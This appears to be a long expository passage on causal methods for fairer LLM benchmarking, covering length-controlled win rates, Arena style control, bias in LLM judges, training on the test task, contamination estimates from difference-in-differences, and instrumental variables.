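A developer could try to exploit the correction by making bad replies very short. Suppose the developer keeps the 10% of a model's replies that are most likely to win and cuts the rest to a few characters. The kept replies are about as long as the baseline's and win 70% of the time. The cut replies all lose, so the raw win rate is 7%. But because nearly all the losing replies are short, the regression can explain the losses with a large length coefficient. It would then predict a win rate of about 70% at equal length.

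Dubois and colleagues tried this attack on replies from GPT-4. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the correction raised it to 25.9%. They then added regularization, a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This reduced the corrected score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on the scores of models that had not been manipulated.

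The attack would not have been worthwhile here, even without the penalty, because the GPT-4 versions near the top of the leaderboard all had corrected scores above 30% with their replies intact. But the example shows how a correction can be wrong when the quality of a reply determines its length.

Dubois and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced score is the average of two win rates, one for replies longer than the baseline's and one for shorter replies. The length-normalized score divides the win rate by a function of the difference in length.

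| Score | Points gained by truncation | Variation between length prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Balancing is a form of stratifying that gives two groups of replies equal weight. It is easy to exploit because one group can consist of only a few intact replies, which then count for half of the score.

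### When longer replies are also better

Quality and length can be correlated even when no one is trying to game the scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group behind Chatbot Arena, gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps may make a reply both longer and better.

Suppose a judge ignores length. A model replies thoroughly to 80% of the instructions, and these replies are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and win 70% of the time. Its other replies are careless, are the same length as the baseline's and win 40% of the time. The raw win rate is 64%. The regression doesn't account for thoroughness, so it attributes the whole difference in win rate to length and estimates a win rate of 40% at equal length. The correction lowers the model's score by 24 points even though the judge has no length bias.

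Measuring thoroughness and adding it to the regression would not fully solve this problem. The model affects how thorough a reply is, so holding thoroughness fixed would remove part of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

An experiment that changes length without changing content is a better check. Reber and colleagues tried to do this by rewriting each reply twice. They found less length bias than comparisons of existing replies had shown, as one would expect if better replies also tend to be longer. LMSYS acknowledged that its own analysis was observational and said it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

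Even a perfect estimate of the controlled direct effect might not be what a user needs. Someone who wants a complete proof has no reason to compare models as if their proofs were the same length. Dubois and colleagues accept that comparing at equal length is a simplifying assumption. Publishing both the raw and controlled scores is the best way to address this objection. The raw score shows which model's replies the judge prefers, and the controlled score estimates whether that preference would hold at equal length. A large difference between them is a reason to look at what the extra words contain.

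### Models that always write long replies

The correction also needs some replies close in length to the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) points out that this condition, called positivity, fails if a model always writes more than the baseline, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected this problem in one of their own results. They had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on replies from a stronger model, which made its replies 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled score rose by 7.0 points, but its largest gains during training on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, were 2.5 and 5.1 points. The difference could also arise because the two benchmarks test different things, and the team did not investigate further.

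The regression formula suggests that a model could keep an unfair advantage if its replies were always much longer than the baseline's. If they are all between two and four standard deviations longer, tanh(D/σ) is always between 0.96 and 1.00. The length term is then almost constant, so the regression can hardly distinguish it from the model term. The penalty on φ favours attributing the wins to the model, which would leave most of the length bonus in the corrected score.

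D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting such a model for shorter or longer replies to supply the missing lengths. But the new replies might also differ in content, as with the concise prompt.

### Stating the length in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that developers could still influence the corrected score. Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, and its length-controlled win rate then ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. The original model scored 22.9%.

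This result does not prove that the regression misjudged the effect of length, because a stricter word limit also changes what a reply says, which can legitimately change the controlled direct effect. But a developer can still gain a few points by trying several limits and reporting the best one.

The paper argues that many prompts leave the desired length unclear and proposes stating a maximum. For each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions, the limit is the length of the shortest reply from three strong models, and that reply is also the baseline. A model automatically loses if its reply exceeds the limit. Otherwise, a judge compares the two replies without seeing the limit.

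Counting every reply over the word limit as a loss prevents a model from winning by exceeding the limit, but it also makes the score depend on how well the model obeys word limits. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version exceeded the limit in 49.3% of its replies and won 29.2% of all comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded it in 10.2% and won 38.5%. When they kept to the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% of its comparisons and Llama about 43%. We can't tell from these percentages which model writes better short replies, because the two models kept to the limit on different instructions. However, Llama's overall lead seems to have come largely from obeying the limit.

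### Style control on Arena leaderboards

Chatbot Arena began to offer a similar correction in August 2024. Its rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength β and the chance that A beats B is logistic(β_A − β_B). Style control adds terms for differences between the two replies:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

LMSYS started with four features: the length of the reply and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each z is based on (feature of A − feature of B)/(feature of A + feature of B), so it reflects the relative difference between the two replies. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale.

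Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, a length difference of one unit on this scale would give the longer reply a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because replies with more lists are also longer.

A model's rank could change a lot even so, as these overall rankings show. Models can tie for the same place.

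| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

As in AlpacaEval, the model determines the length and formatting of its replies, so these are mediators, although LMSYS calls length a confounder. The adjusted strengths therefore estimate direct effects. LMSYS hopes they will better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", but the same objection applies, that good content may come with a particular style.

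Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates a single set of style coefficients for all models. This makes it harder for one developer to distort the correction by truncating replies. It also helps with models that always write long replies, because the effect of length can be estimated from other models. But this assumes that extra length helps every model equally, which would be wrong if one model adds explanations and another adds padding.

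Arena later created a version that also controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, caution that a positive tone may itself be related to the quality of the answer. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for length, formatting and loading time. Whether to control for loading time also depends on the leaderboard's purpose, since a slow reply is worse for the person waiting even if the text is just as good.

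Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the version without style control the default for search in August 2025 because response style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. A style coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

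In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression. It had begun turning some ordinary conversations into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, the reply on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies. A reply's position is easier to correct for than its length, because the model does not choose the position and it is unrelated to the reply's quality.

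### Estimating several biases of a judge together

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines several such corrections for MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions. GPT-4 had judged the replies both by choosing between pairs and by scoring single replies. Katoch and colleagues assume that both kinds of judgment reflect the same underlying ability in each model, and they estimate that ability from both at once.

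The model for the paired judgments is a Bradley–Terry model with terms for length, position and the judge's preference for models from its own family. The model for the single scores includes the difficulty of the question and the strictness of the judge. It also allows unequal steps on the scale, since the difference between a 9 and a 10 may differ from that between a 5 and a 6.

| Bias | Estimate (log-odds) | 95% confidence interval |
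|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | +0.163 | 0.058 to 0.268 |
| Position | −0.165 | −0.253 to 0.076 |
| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | Not reported |

By this estimate, a reply that is one standard deviation longer has a 54% chance of beating an equally good one (interval 51% to 57%). Katoch and colleagues conclude that the judge prefers longer replies whatever their quality, but their evidence does not fully support this because the regression controls for each model's general ability and not for the quality of individual replies. If a model's longer replies are also its better ones, some of the 0.163 estimate reflects the judge's preference for quality.

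The paper also presents position bias as confirmed, but the interval for its estimate includes zero. The largest of the three estimated biases is the judge's preference for its own model family, whose reply it chooses about 60% of the time when two replies are equally good. Removing this bias should lower the scores of models from that family, but models affiliated with the judge's provider had the largest upward corrections. Other terms in the statistical model may explain this, but the paper does not show which ones.

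Dubois and colleagues studied the same question in 2024 by changing the judge. When they replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Mistral Large, Mistral Large's own length-controlled score rose from 32.7% to 45.5%. The five models they compared ranked in the same order under both judges and under Claude 3 Opus.

Katoch and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between two rankings of the MT-Bench models, so the rankings order about one pair of models in ten differently. The paper says the rankings come from "two frameworks", which could mean either paired judgments and single scores or the uncorrected and corrected models. The disagreement would then come either from how researchers ask a judge for its opinion or from correcting for the judge's biases. Katoch and colleagues say that more data of the same kind would not remove it. Their corrections cover only the biases they named, and would miss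 a hidden factor that influences several judges in the same way.

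## Separating ability from exposure to the test task

Even with identical questions and replies of equal length, a comparison between two models can be unfair if one developer trained its model on questions similar to those in the test. Training data affects both a model's ability and its familiarity with the test. This opens a backdoor path, ability ← training data → familiarity → score, so training data confounds the relation between ability and score. Ordinary adjustment is rarely possible, because developers seldom publish enough about their data for anyone to measure familiarity.

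### Leaked questions and legitimate practice

Leakage, or contamination, means that a benchmark's own questions got into the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from training on the test task, which is any use of knowledge about the test during training. For example, a model may have trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from the benchmark. Researchers agree that test questions should not be in the training data, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

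Models can be exposed to a test task in many ways. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 added examples of instructions and answers to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the best matches. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the closest example, so training on them is quite different from copying the test.

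### Newer and older models with the same compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models that had not had further training as chatbots. The models dated from 2021 to 2024 and had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, which tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps. The researchers split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention training on the test task at about that time. They then fitted

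A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B has compute comparable to that of the much larger Llama 2 70B because it trained on 7.5 times as much text. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, r is the accuracy of guessing, and ε is noise. Below the threshold c, extra compute does not improve accuracy. θ is the average accuracy gap between newer and older models with the same compute.

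Newer models outscored older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark and retested them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps became small and statistically insignificant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, and some that had scored at the level of guessing improved by more than ten points.

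The adjustment also changed the rankings, moving models by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model by 21 places. It also lowered the amount of compute at which an ability seemed to emerge. Without fine-tuning, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their compute reached about 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, so part of the apparent sudden gain in knowledge was probably a gain in skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

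### Two ways to recreate the gap

If training on the test task explains the gap, deliberately training older models on that task should produce a similar one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, as one would expect if only some newer models had trained on the task. Further fine-tuning of both the copies and the originals removed the difference between them.

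They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only the models' compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time for MMLU and 73.9% for GSM8K, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 52% on both benchmarks.

The second experiment changed the test instead of the models. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without seeing the options listed. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU, and fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data removed that lead. Giving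 MMLU in the cloze format made its gap small and insignificant.

This is good evidence that leaked answers are not the main explanation for the MMLU results, because a model that had memorised the answers should have had some advantage in either format. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

### What the causal interpretation assumes

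In the causal graph drawn by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, a model's recency affects its compute, its training on the test task and its accuracy. Compute affects test-task training and accuracy, and test-task training affects accuracy. Test-task training is a mediator in this graph because the cause of interest is recency, although the paper's title uses the word "confounds". The gap after fine-tuning is therefore a controlled direct effect, like the length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's regression only predicts the result at equal length, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues intervene on the mediator, T, which they write as do(T = t), and measure the result.

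| Effect of recency, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through training on the test task (standard error) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Direct (standard error) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The main assumption is saturation, meaning that after enough practice, more practice no longer raises the score. Suppose practice can add up to 20 points. An older model has gained none of them, and an equally able newer model has gained 15. Fine-tuning worth 20 points or more would bring both to the 20-point limit. Fine-tuning worth only 10 would bring the newer model to the limit but leave the older one 10 points behind, and the analyst would wrongly attribute that gap to ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that their fine-tuning was sufficient because the older models caught up. This is only partial evidence, since it depends on the models having been equally able.

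They also assume that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining, and that the effects of compute, recency and practice add up in a simple way. Because the analysis holds compute fixed, an unmeasured common cause of compute and accuracy could bias it. For instance, a well-funded laboratory may use more compute and also clean its data more carefully.

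Based on the standard errors in the table, the 95% interval for the direct effect is roughly −2 to 1 points on MMLU, but −6 to 6 on GSM8K. The mathematics result is therefore consistent with a real improvement of several points.

### Does equal training erase real differences?

Fine-tuning could also teach the older models something new. The cloze results make this unlikely for MMLU, where the gap disappeared without any fine-tuning. But there is no similar check for GSM8K, and 600,000 worked problems might well teach a model to reason about arithmetic. In that case, newer models really were better at mathematics, and the experiment showed only that a little extra training could have given older models the same ability.

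In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) use a method that is less able to teach models something new. They give each model one solved example and then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had outperformed it by an average of 27 points in their original papers, but this gap almost vanished after all the models received the same training. Part of the change may come from differences in testing procedure, because the 27-point figure comes from other researchers' reports. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so the method does not erase every difference.

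Fine-tuning initially made several newer models worse, including Llama 3 8B, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for these models. As a further check, they gave every newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' learning rates unchanged. The gap on MMLU moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

On two harder benchmarks, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% (MMLU Pro) and 33% (the most difficult part of MATH), and the lead remained significant on both. The researchers suggest that the practice data did not fit these tests well, since MMLU Pro offers ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The explanation is plausible, but an analyst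 who blames every remaining gap on unsuitable practice data could never find a real improvement. It would be better to decide in advance what counts as enough practice.

The choice of practice data can greatly affect a model's benchmark score. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the source. Their own method uses a single solved example, and replacing that example with another changed accuracy by less than 1%.

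Equal training also takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 processors to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them.

### Whether rankings agree after equal training

If unequal practice distorts rankings, giving every model the same practice should make rankings from different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this by fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

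The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The largest changes were for benchmarks that had looked like outliers. For NQ-Open, a question-answering test, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the rankings agree because of something already present in the models, and not because fine-tuning wiped out every difference except size. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked the base models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025. This ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The average was only 0.51 for models that had already had instruction training. Fine-tuning may still have removed narrower skills, since a single underlying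 factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before it and 86% after, and some of the lost variation may have been real specialisation.

The choice of benchmarks may also have helped. Zhang and colleagues excluded six because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than 20% of the models. They recommend the method for choosing a model to adapt further, and ordinary testing for choosing a model to use as is.

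Equal training could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers, which is in a Nash equilibrium when no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. The paper proves that current benchmarks have no such equilibrium. It also proves that, under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test produces exactly one, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

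### Difference-in-differences

Giving every model the same fine-tuning equalizes their practice, but models that have seen leaked answers still have an advantage. To measure the effect of a leak, an analyst can compare the change in accuracy on the leaked questions with the change on the other questions. Suppose a model has these scores before and after a stage of training that included some of the test questions.

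| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | 40% | 62% | +22 |
| Other questions | 44% | 54% | +10 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is

(leaked after − leaked before) − (other after − other before) = 22 − 10 = 12 points.

The 22-point rise overstates the effect because the model also improved on questions that had not leaked. The leaked questions were harder to begin with, so the 8-point difference in final scores understates the effect.

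The estimate relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the leak, accuracy on the two sets would have changed by the same amount. The sets may differ in difficulty, as they do here, but the rest of the training must raise accuracy equally on both. This assumption can fail when accuracy starts near 100%. If accuracy on the other questions had started at 95%, it could not have risen by 10 points.

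The ten points that the model gained on the other questions may come from practice on similar tasks. Difference-in-differences subtracts those points, so it measures the effect of the leak but not of training on the test task. It will underestimate the leak's effect if leaked questions also help the model answer the others. Opoku and Banahene (2026) found a possible case of this in *CleanScore* when they trained two small models on half of a set of 120 mathematics questions. The models' advantage on the published wording appeared across the whole set rather than mainly on the half they had seen.

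### Memorisation during training

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this design to measure how much a language model memorises from each part of its training data. With Ȳ as the model's average performance on a set of texts, the effect at step c of having trained on batch g is

[Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)],

where ∞ marks texts that the model never trained on and g − 1 is the step just before training on the batch. Performance is the log of the probability that the model gives to a text. Besides parallel trends, the method assumes no anticipation, meaning that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it.

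A simpler method compares trained and untrained texts only at step c. This works if both are random samples from the same source, but researchers often remove duplicates from the training set and not from the comparison set. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap between the two sets, and under mild conditions its estimates are also more precise.

Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They measured 14,300 training texts and 2,000 texts outside the training data at 96 points during training. Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, many earlier batches had no detectable effect, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent ones. The pattern in the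 410-million-parameter model predicted that in the largest model well.

These results concern how well a model predicts a text, so they do not show how many points a leaked question adds to a benchmark score.

### How much a leak adds to a score

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how leaked answers affect scores by controlling which answers were leaked. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and nothing in the task revealed which was right. For each language model and type of task, Singh trained one version on the answers to half the tasks and another on the rest. Every task therefore had a score from a version trained on its answer and a score from a version that was not, which removes the need to assume parallel trends.

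Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The effect persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. Analysts cannot use these numbers to correct scores on other benchmarks, because a model can solve many real test questions without a leak, and each leaked answer appeared 64 times in Singh's training data.

Accuracy gains from leaked questions can persist after rewording, which is a problem for a popular check that compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on paraphrases that the models had never seen. The check would detect only the 6-point difference. They estimate that it misses 76% of the effect,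 with an interval from 50 to 113%.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, use the same check in a form of difference-in-differences. They take the score gap between original and paraphrased questions for the model under test and subtract the gap for a clean model. The subtraction is needed because paraphrasing can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for models that had trained on leaked tests and −1.2 points for two models that had trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions, so the measure does not seem to count legitimate practice as a leak.

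The rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997. This alone is weak evidence that leaks do not affect rankings, since much of a leak's effect can carry over to paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng's comparison with newly written questions, which gave a correlation of 0.972, is more convincing. Leaks therefore seem to have changed the order of these models much less than unequal practice did in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study.

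### When the training data are secret

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the developers of most models publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders cannot measure it. Lesci and colleagues' method also cannot be used without the intermediate versions of a model.

An alternative is to compare models trained before a benchmark's release with models trained after it. Xiao and Cheng tried this, but nine of the 11 benchmarks had no models from before their release, which violates positivity. In a larger collection, the earlier models were few and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K changed sign depending on how they averaged the questions.

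A more promising approach is to compare questions from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) did this for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Before the cutoff, GPT-4 was more likely to solve problems that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub. After the cutoff, there was no significant association. If popular problems were simply easier, the association should have continued.

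Models with different training cutoffs can serve as controls for changes in the questions over time. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) tests whether training cutoffs explain why language models disagree when they rate the sentiment of company calls. Two of its seven models had cutoffs during 2024, and the other five provided the common trend. Disagreement changed by 0.020 at DeepSeek's cutoff, compared with average disagreement of 0.46, and did not detectably change at Qwen's. The cutoffs therefore explain little of the disagreement.

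A model may still be contaminated even if its scores do not drop after the cutoff. Earlier work had found a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but the drop disappeared when *Test of Time* (2025) had a language model rewrite problems from the benchmark. Analysts should therefore test the original wording as well as any rewritten version.

Paraphrase checks need only the model's answers, so they also work on closed models. A large gap is a warning sign unless new, unpublished questions show a similar gap when paraphrased. A small gap is less informative because, if the 76% estimate applied elsewhere, a 5-point gap could come from a leak that raised the score by about 21 points.

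Practice on the test task raises scores on old, new and paraphrased questions alike, so comparing those scores cannot detect it. Fine-tuning all the models equally can adjust for it, but some commercial providers do not make their models easy to fine-tune.

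## Using instrumental variables when a confounder is not measured

Adjustment removes only the confounders that an analyst has measured. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, where ordinary samples do not record one confounder, the difficulty of each attempt. In samples from one small model, longer reasoning was correlated with lower accuracy (−0.252). This does not show that longer reasoning causes errors, because the longer attempts were also the harder ones. When the researchers compared versions of the same reasoning plan written at different lengths, the correlation fell to about zero.

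Those researchers could change the length of the reasoning directly. An analyst who can't do this may be able to use an instrument, which shifts the suspected cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. For example, the economist David Card's well-known study of education and earnings used living near a college as the instrument.

### The three conditions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how reply length affects an LLM judge's verdict, and adds an instruction to write at length to a random half of a model's prompts. The instruction is a valid instrument for length if it meets three conditions:

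- Relevance: the instruction changes the length of the replies.
- Exclusion: the instruction affects the verdict only by changing the length.
- Independence: the instruction and the verdict have no common cause.

Random assignment guarantees independence, and the researcher can check relevance by counting words, so exclusion is the difficult condition here. In observational data, both exclusion and independence are in doubt, and *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that no statistical test can establish either. For example, social scientists once used rainfall as an instrument for the effect of economic activity on civil conflict, until critics pointed out that rain could be related to conflict in other ways.

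### Dividing one difference by another

Let Z be 1 for prompts with the instruction and 0 for the rest, let D be the length of the reply in hundreds of words, and let Y be 1 if the reply wins. Suppose that

Y = a + βD + U,

where β is the effect of 100 extra words and U stands for everything else that affects the verdict, including the quality of the reply. Regressing Y on D gives the wrong β if better replies tend to be longer, because U and D are then correlated. But U has the same average with and without the instruction, so it cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

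E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = β · { E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] }.

Dividing both sides by the difference in length gives the Wald estimator:

β = (difference in win rate) / (difference in length).

In a hypothetical experiment, the instruction adds 200 words and raises the win rate by 10 percentage points, so each extra 100 words raises the win rate by 5 points. In the raw data, replies that are 100 words longer have a win rate 8 points higher. The other 3 points would come from the tendency of better replies to be longer.

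Now suppose the instruction also improves the content, which adds 4 points. Then only 6 of the 10 points come from length, so the true effect is 3 points per 100 words. The estimate of 5 is too high by 2 points per 100 words, which is the instruction's direct effect on the score (4 points) divided by its effect on length (200 words). A larger experiment would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

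Two-stage least squares extends the calculation to several instruments and measured variables. The analyst

1. regresses length on the instruction and uses the result to predict the length of each reply
2. regresses the verdict on the predicted length.

If replies average 300 words without the instruction and 500 with it, the predicted length takes only those two values. If the win rates are 45% without the instruction and 55% with it, the slope is 5 percentage points per 100 words, the same as the Wald estimate. The analyst can add a measured variable, such as the topic of the question, to both stages. To estimate the effects of several causes at once, such as length and the number of lists, the analyst needs at least as many instruments as causes.

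### Checking the exclusion condition

Instructions of this kind probably change more than length. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), strongly urging models to make an effort added about 17 words to their essays. It also raised ratings of the depth of the argument by 0.39 standard deviations and of its coherence by 0.29. An analyst who used that request as an instrument for length would attribute the higher ratings to the extra 17 words. Using Dubois and colleagues' prompts for concise and detailed replies as an instrument could lead to the same error.

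Several checks can show that exclusion fails, but none can prove that it holds. One check uses questions for which the instruction should not change the length of the reply, such as those that require a single number. If the win rate rises on these questions, the instruction is affecting the verdict other than through length. The researcher should choose the questions beforehand, because selecting them by the length of the replies could introduce selection bias.

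Another check is to use two instructions. Suppose a second instruction improves the content by the same 4 points but adds only 100 words. It raises the win rate by 3 + 4 = 7 points, which gives an estimate of 7 points per 100 words. The first estimate was 5, and the disagreement is a sign that at least one estimate is wrong. Comparing the two instructions with each other gives (10 − 7)/(2 − 1) = 3, the correct answer, because the content effect cancels. One could therefore ask for equally thorough replies with different word limits, although a tight limit may force the model to leave something out.

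Sheth and colleagues similarly treat agreement between instruments as indirect evidence that they are valid. But two instruments can agree because they share a flaw. If both instructions added 200 words and content worth 4 points, both estimates would be 5.

The wording of an instruction can also have effects unrelated to its meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of a prompt edit with that of harmless rewording. Here, the researcher could add a sentence that does not mention length and see whether the win rate changes. The judge should not see any of the added sentences, or it may reward the model for obeying them.

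### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely shifts the suspected cause. Suppose the invented experiment used 805 questions, as AlpacaEval does, with the instruction added to half of them. With win rates near 50%, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Dividing by two gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for the effect of 100 words, and a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 to 8.5. Even with this fairly strong instrument, the interval includes the raw figure of 8. Collecting both kinds of reply to every question would reduce the standard error, because differences between questions would no longer add noise.

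If the instruction added only 10 words, the same sampling error would correspond to 35 points per 100 words. A violation of the exclusion restriction would also cause more bias, since a direct effect of 4 points would bias the estimate by 40 points per 100 words.

The first-stage check measures how clearly the instrument shifts the cause. With one instrument, the F statistic is the shift divided by its standard error, squared. If the standard error is 20 words, a shift of 200 words gives F = 100 and a shift of 10 words gives F = 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument is weak if F is below 10. Combining many weak instruments does not solve the problem, because the first stage then fits random variation in length and the estimate moves back towards the raw association.

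### Which cases the estimate describes

The estimate reflects only the cases where the instrument changes the answer's length. In the invented experiment, half the questions might be open-ended, with the instruction adding 400 words and 20 points, while the other half ask for a single fact and get the same short answer either way. The averages are still 200 words and 10 points, but the estimate of 5 points per 100 words describes only the open-ended questions. Padding a one-line answer to 100 words might well lower its chance of winning.

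This interpretation also requires that the instruction never shorten a reply. If it lengthened some replies and shortened others, the shortened ones would have negative weight in the estimate, which could then fall outside the range of the two groups' effects.

### Another domain's images as an instrument

Most proposals to use instruments against spurious correlations are methods for training better models. In *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021) train image classifiers meant to work in a new domain, for example on sketches after training on photographs and cartoons. They treat an image's features as the suspected cause, its label as the outcome, and background and lighting as hidden confounders.

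The method uses the features of images from another domain as the instrument. A cartoon dog and a photographed dog have the same general shape, but the cartoon is unrelated to the lighting in the photograph. The first stage learns to predict one domain's image features from the other's, and the second trains the classifier on the predicted features. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the method averaged 84.42% accuracy in the unseen domain, compared with 81.63% without the instrumental-variable step. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects, the figures were 64.23% and 61.90%. Yuan and colleagues chose their settings using validation images from the test domain, so these scores may be optimistic.

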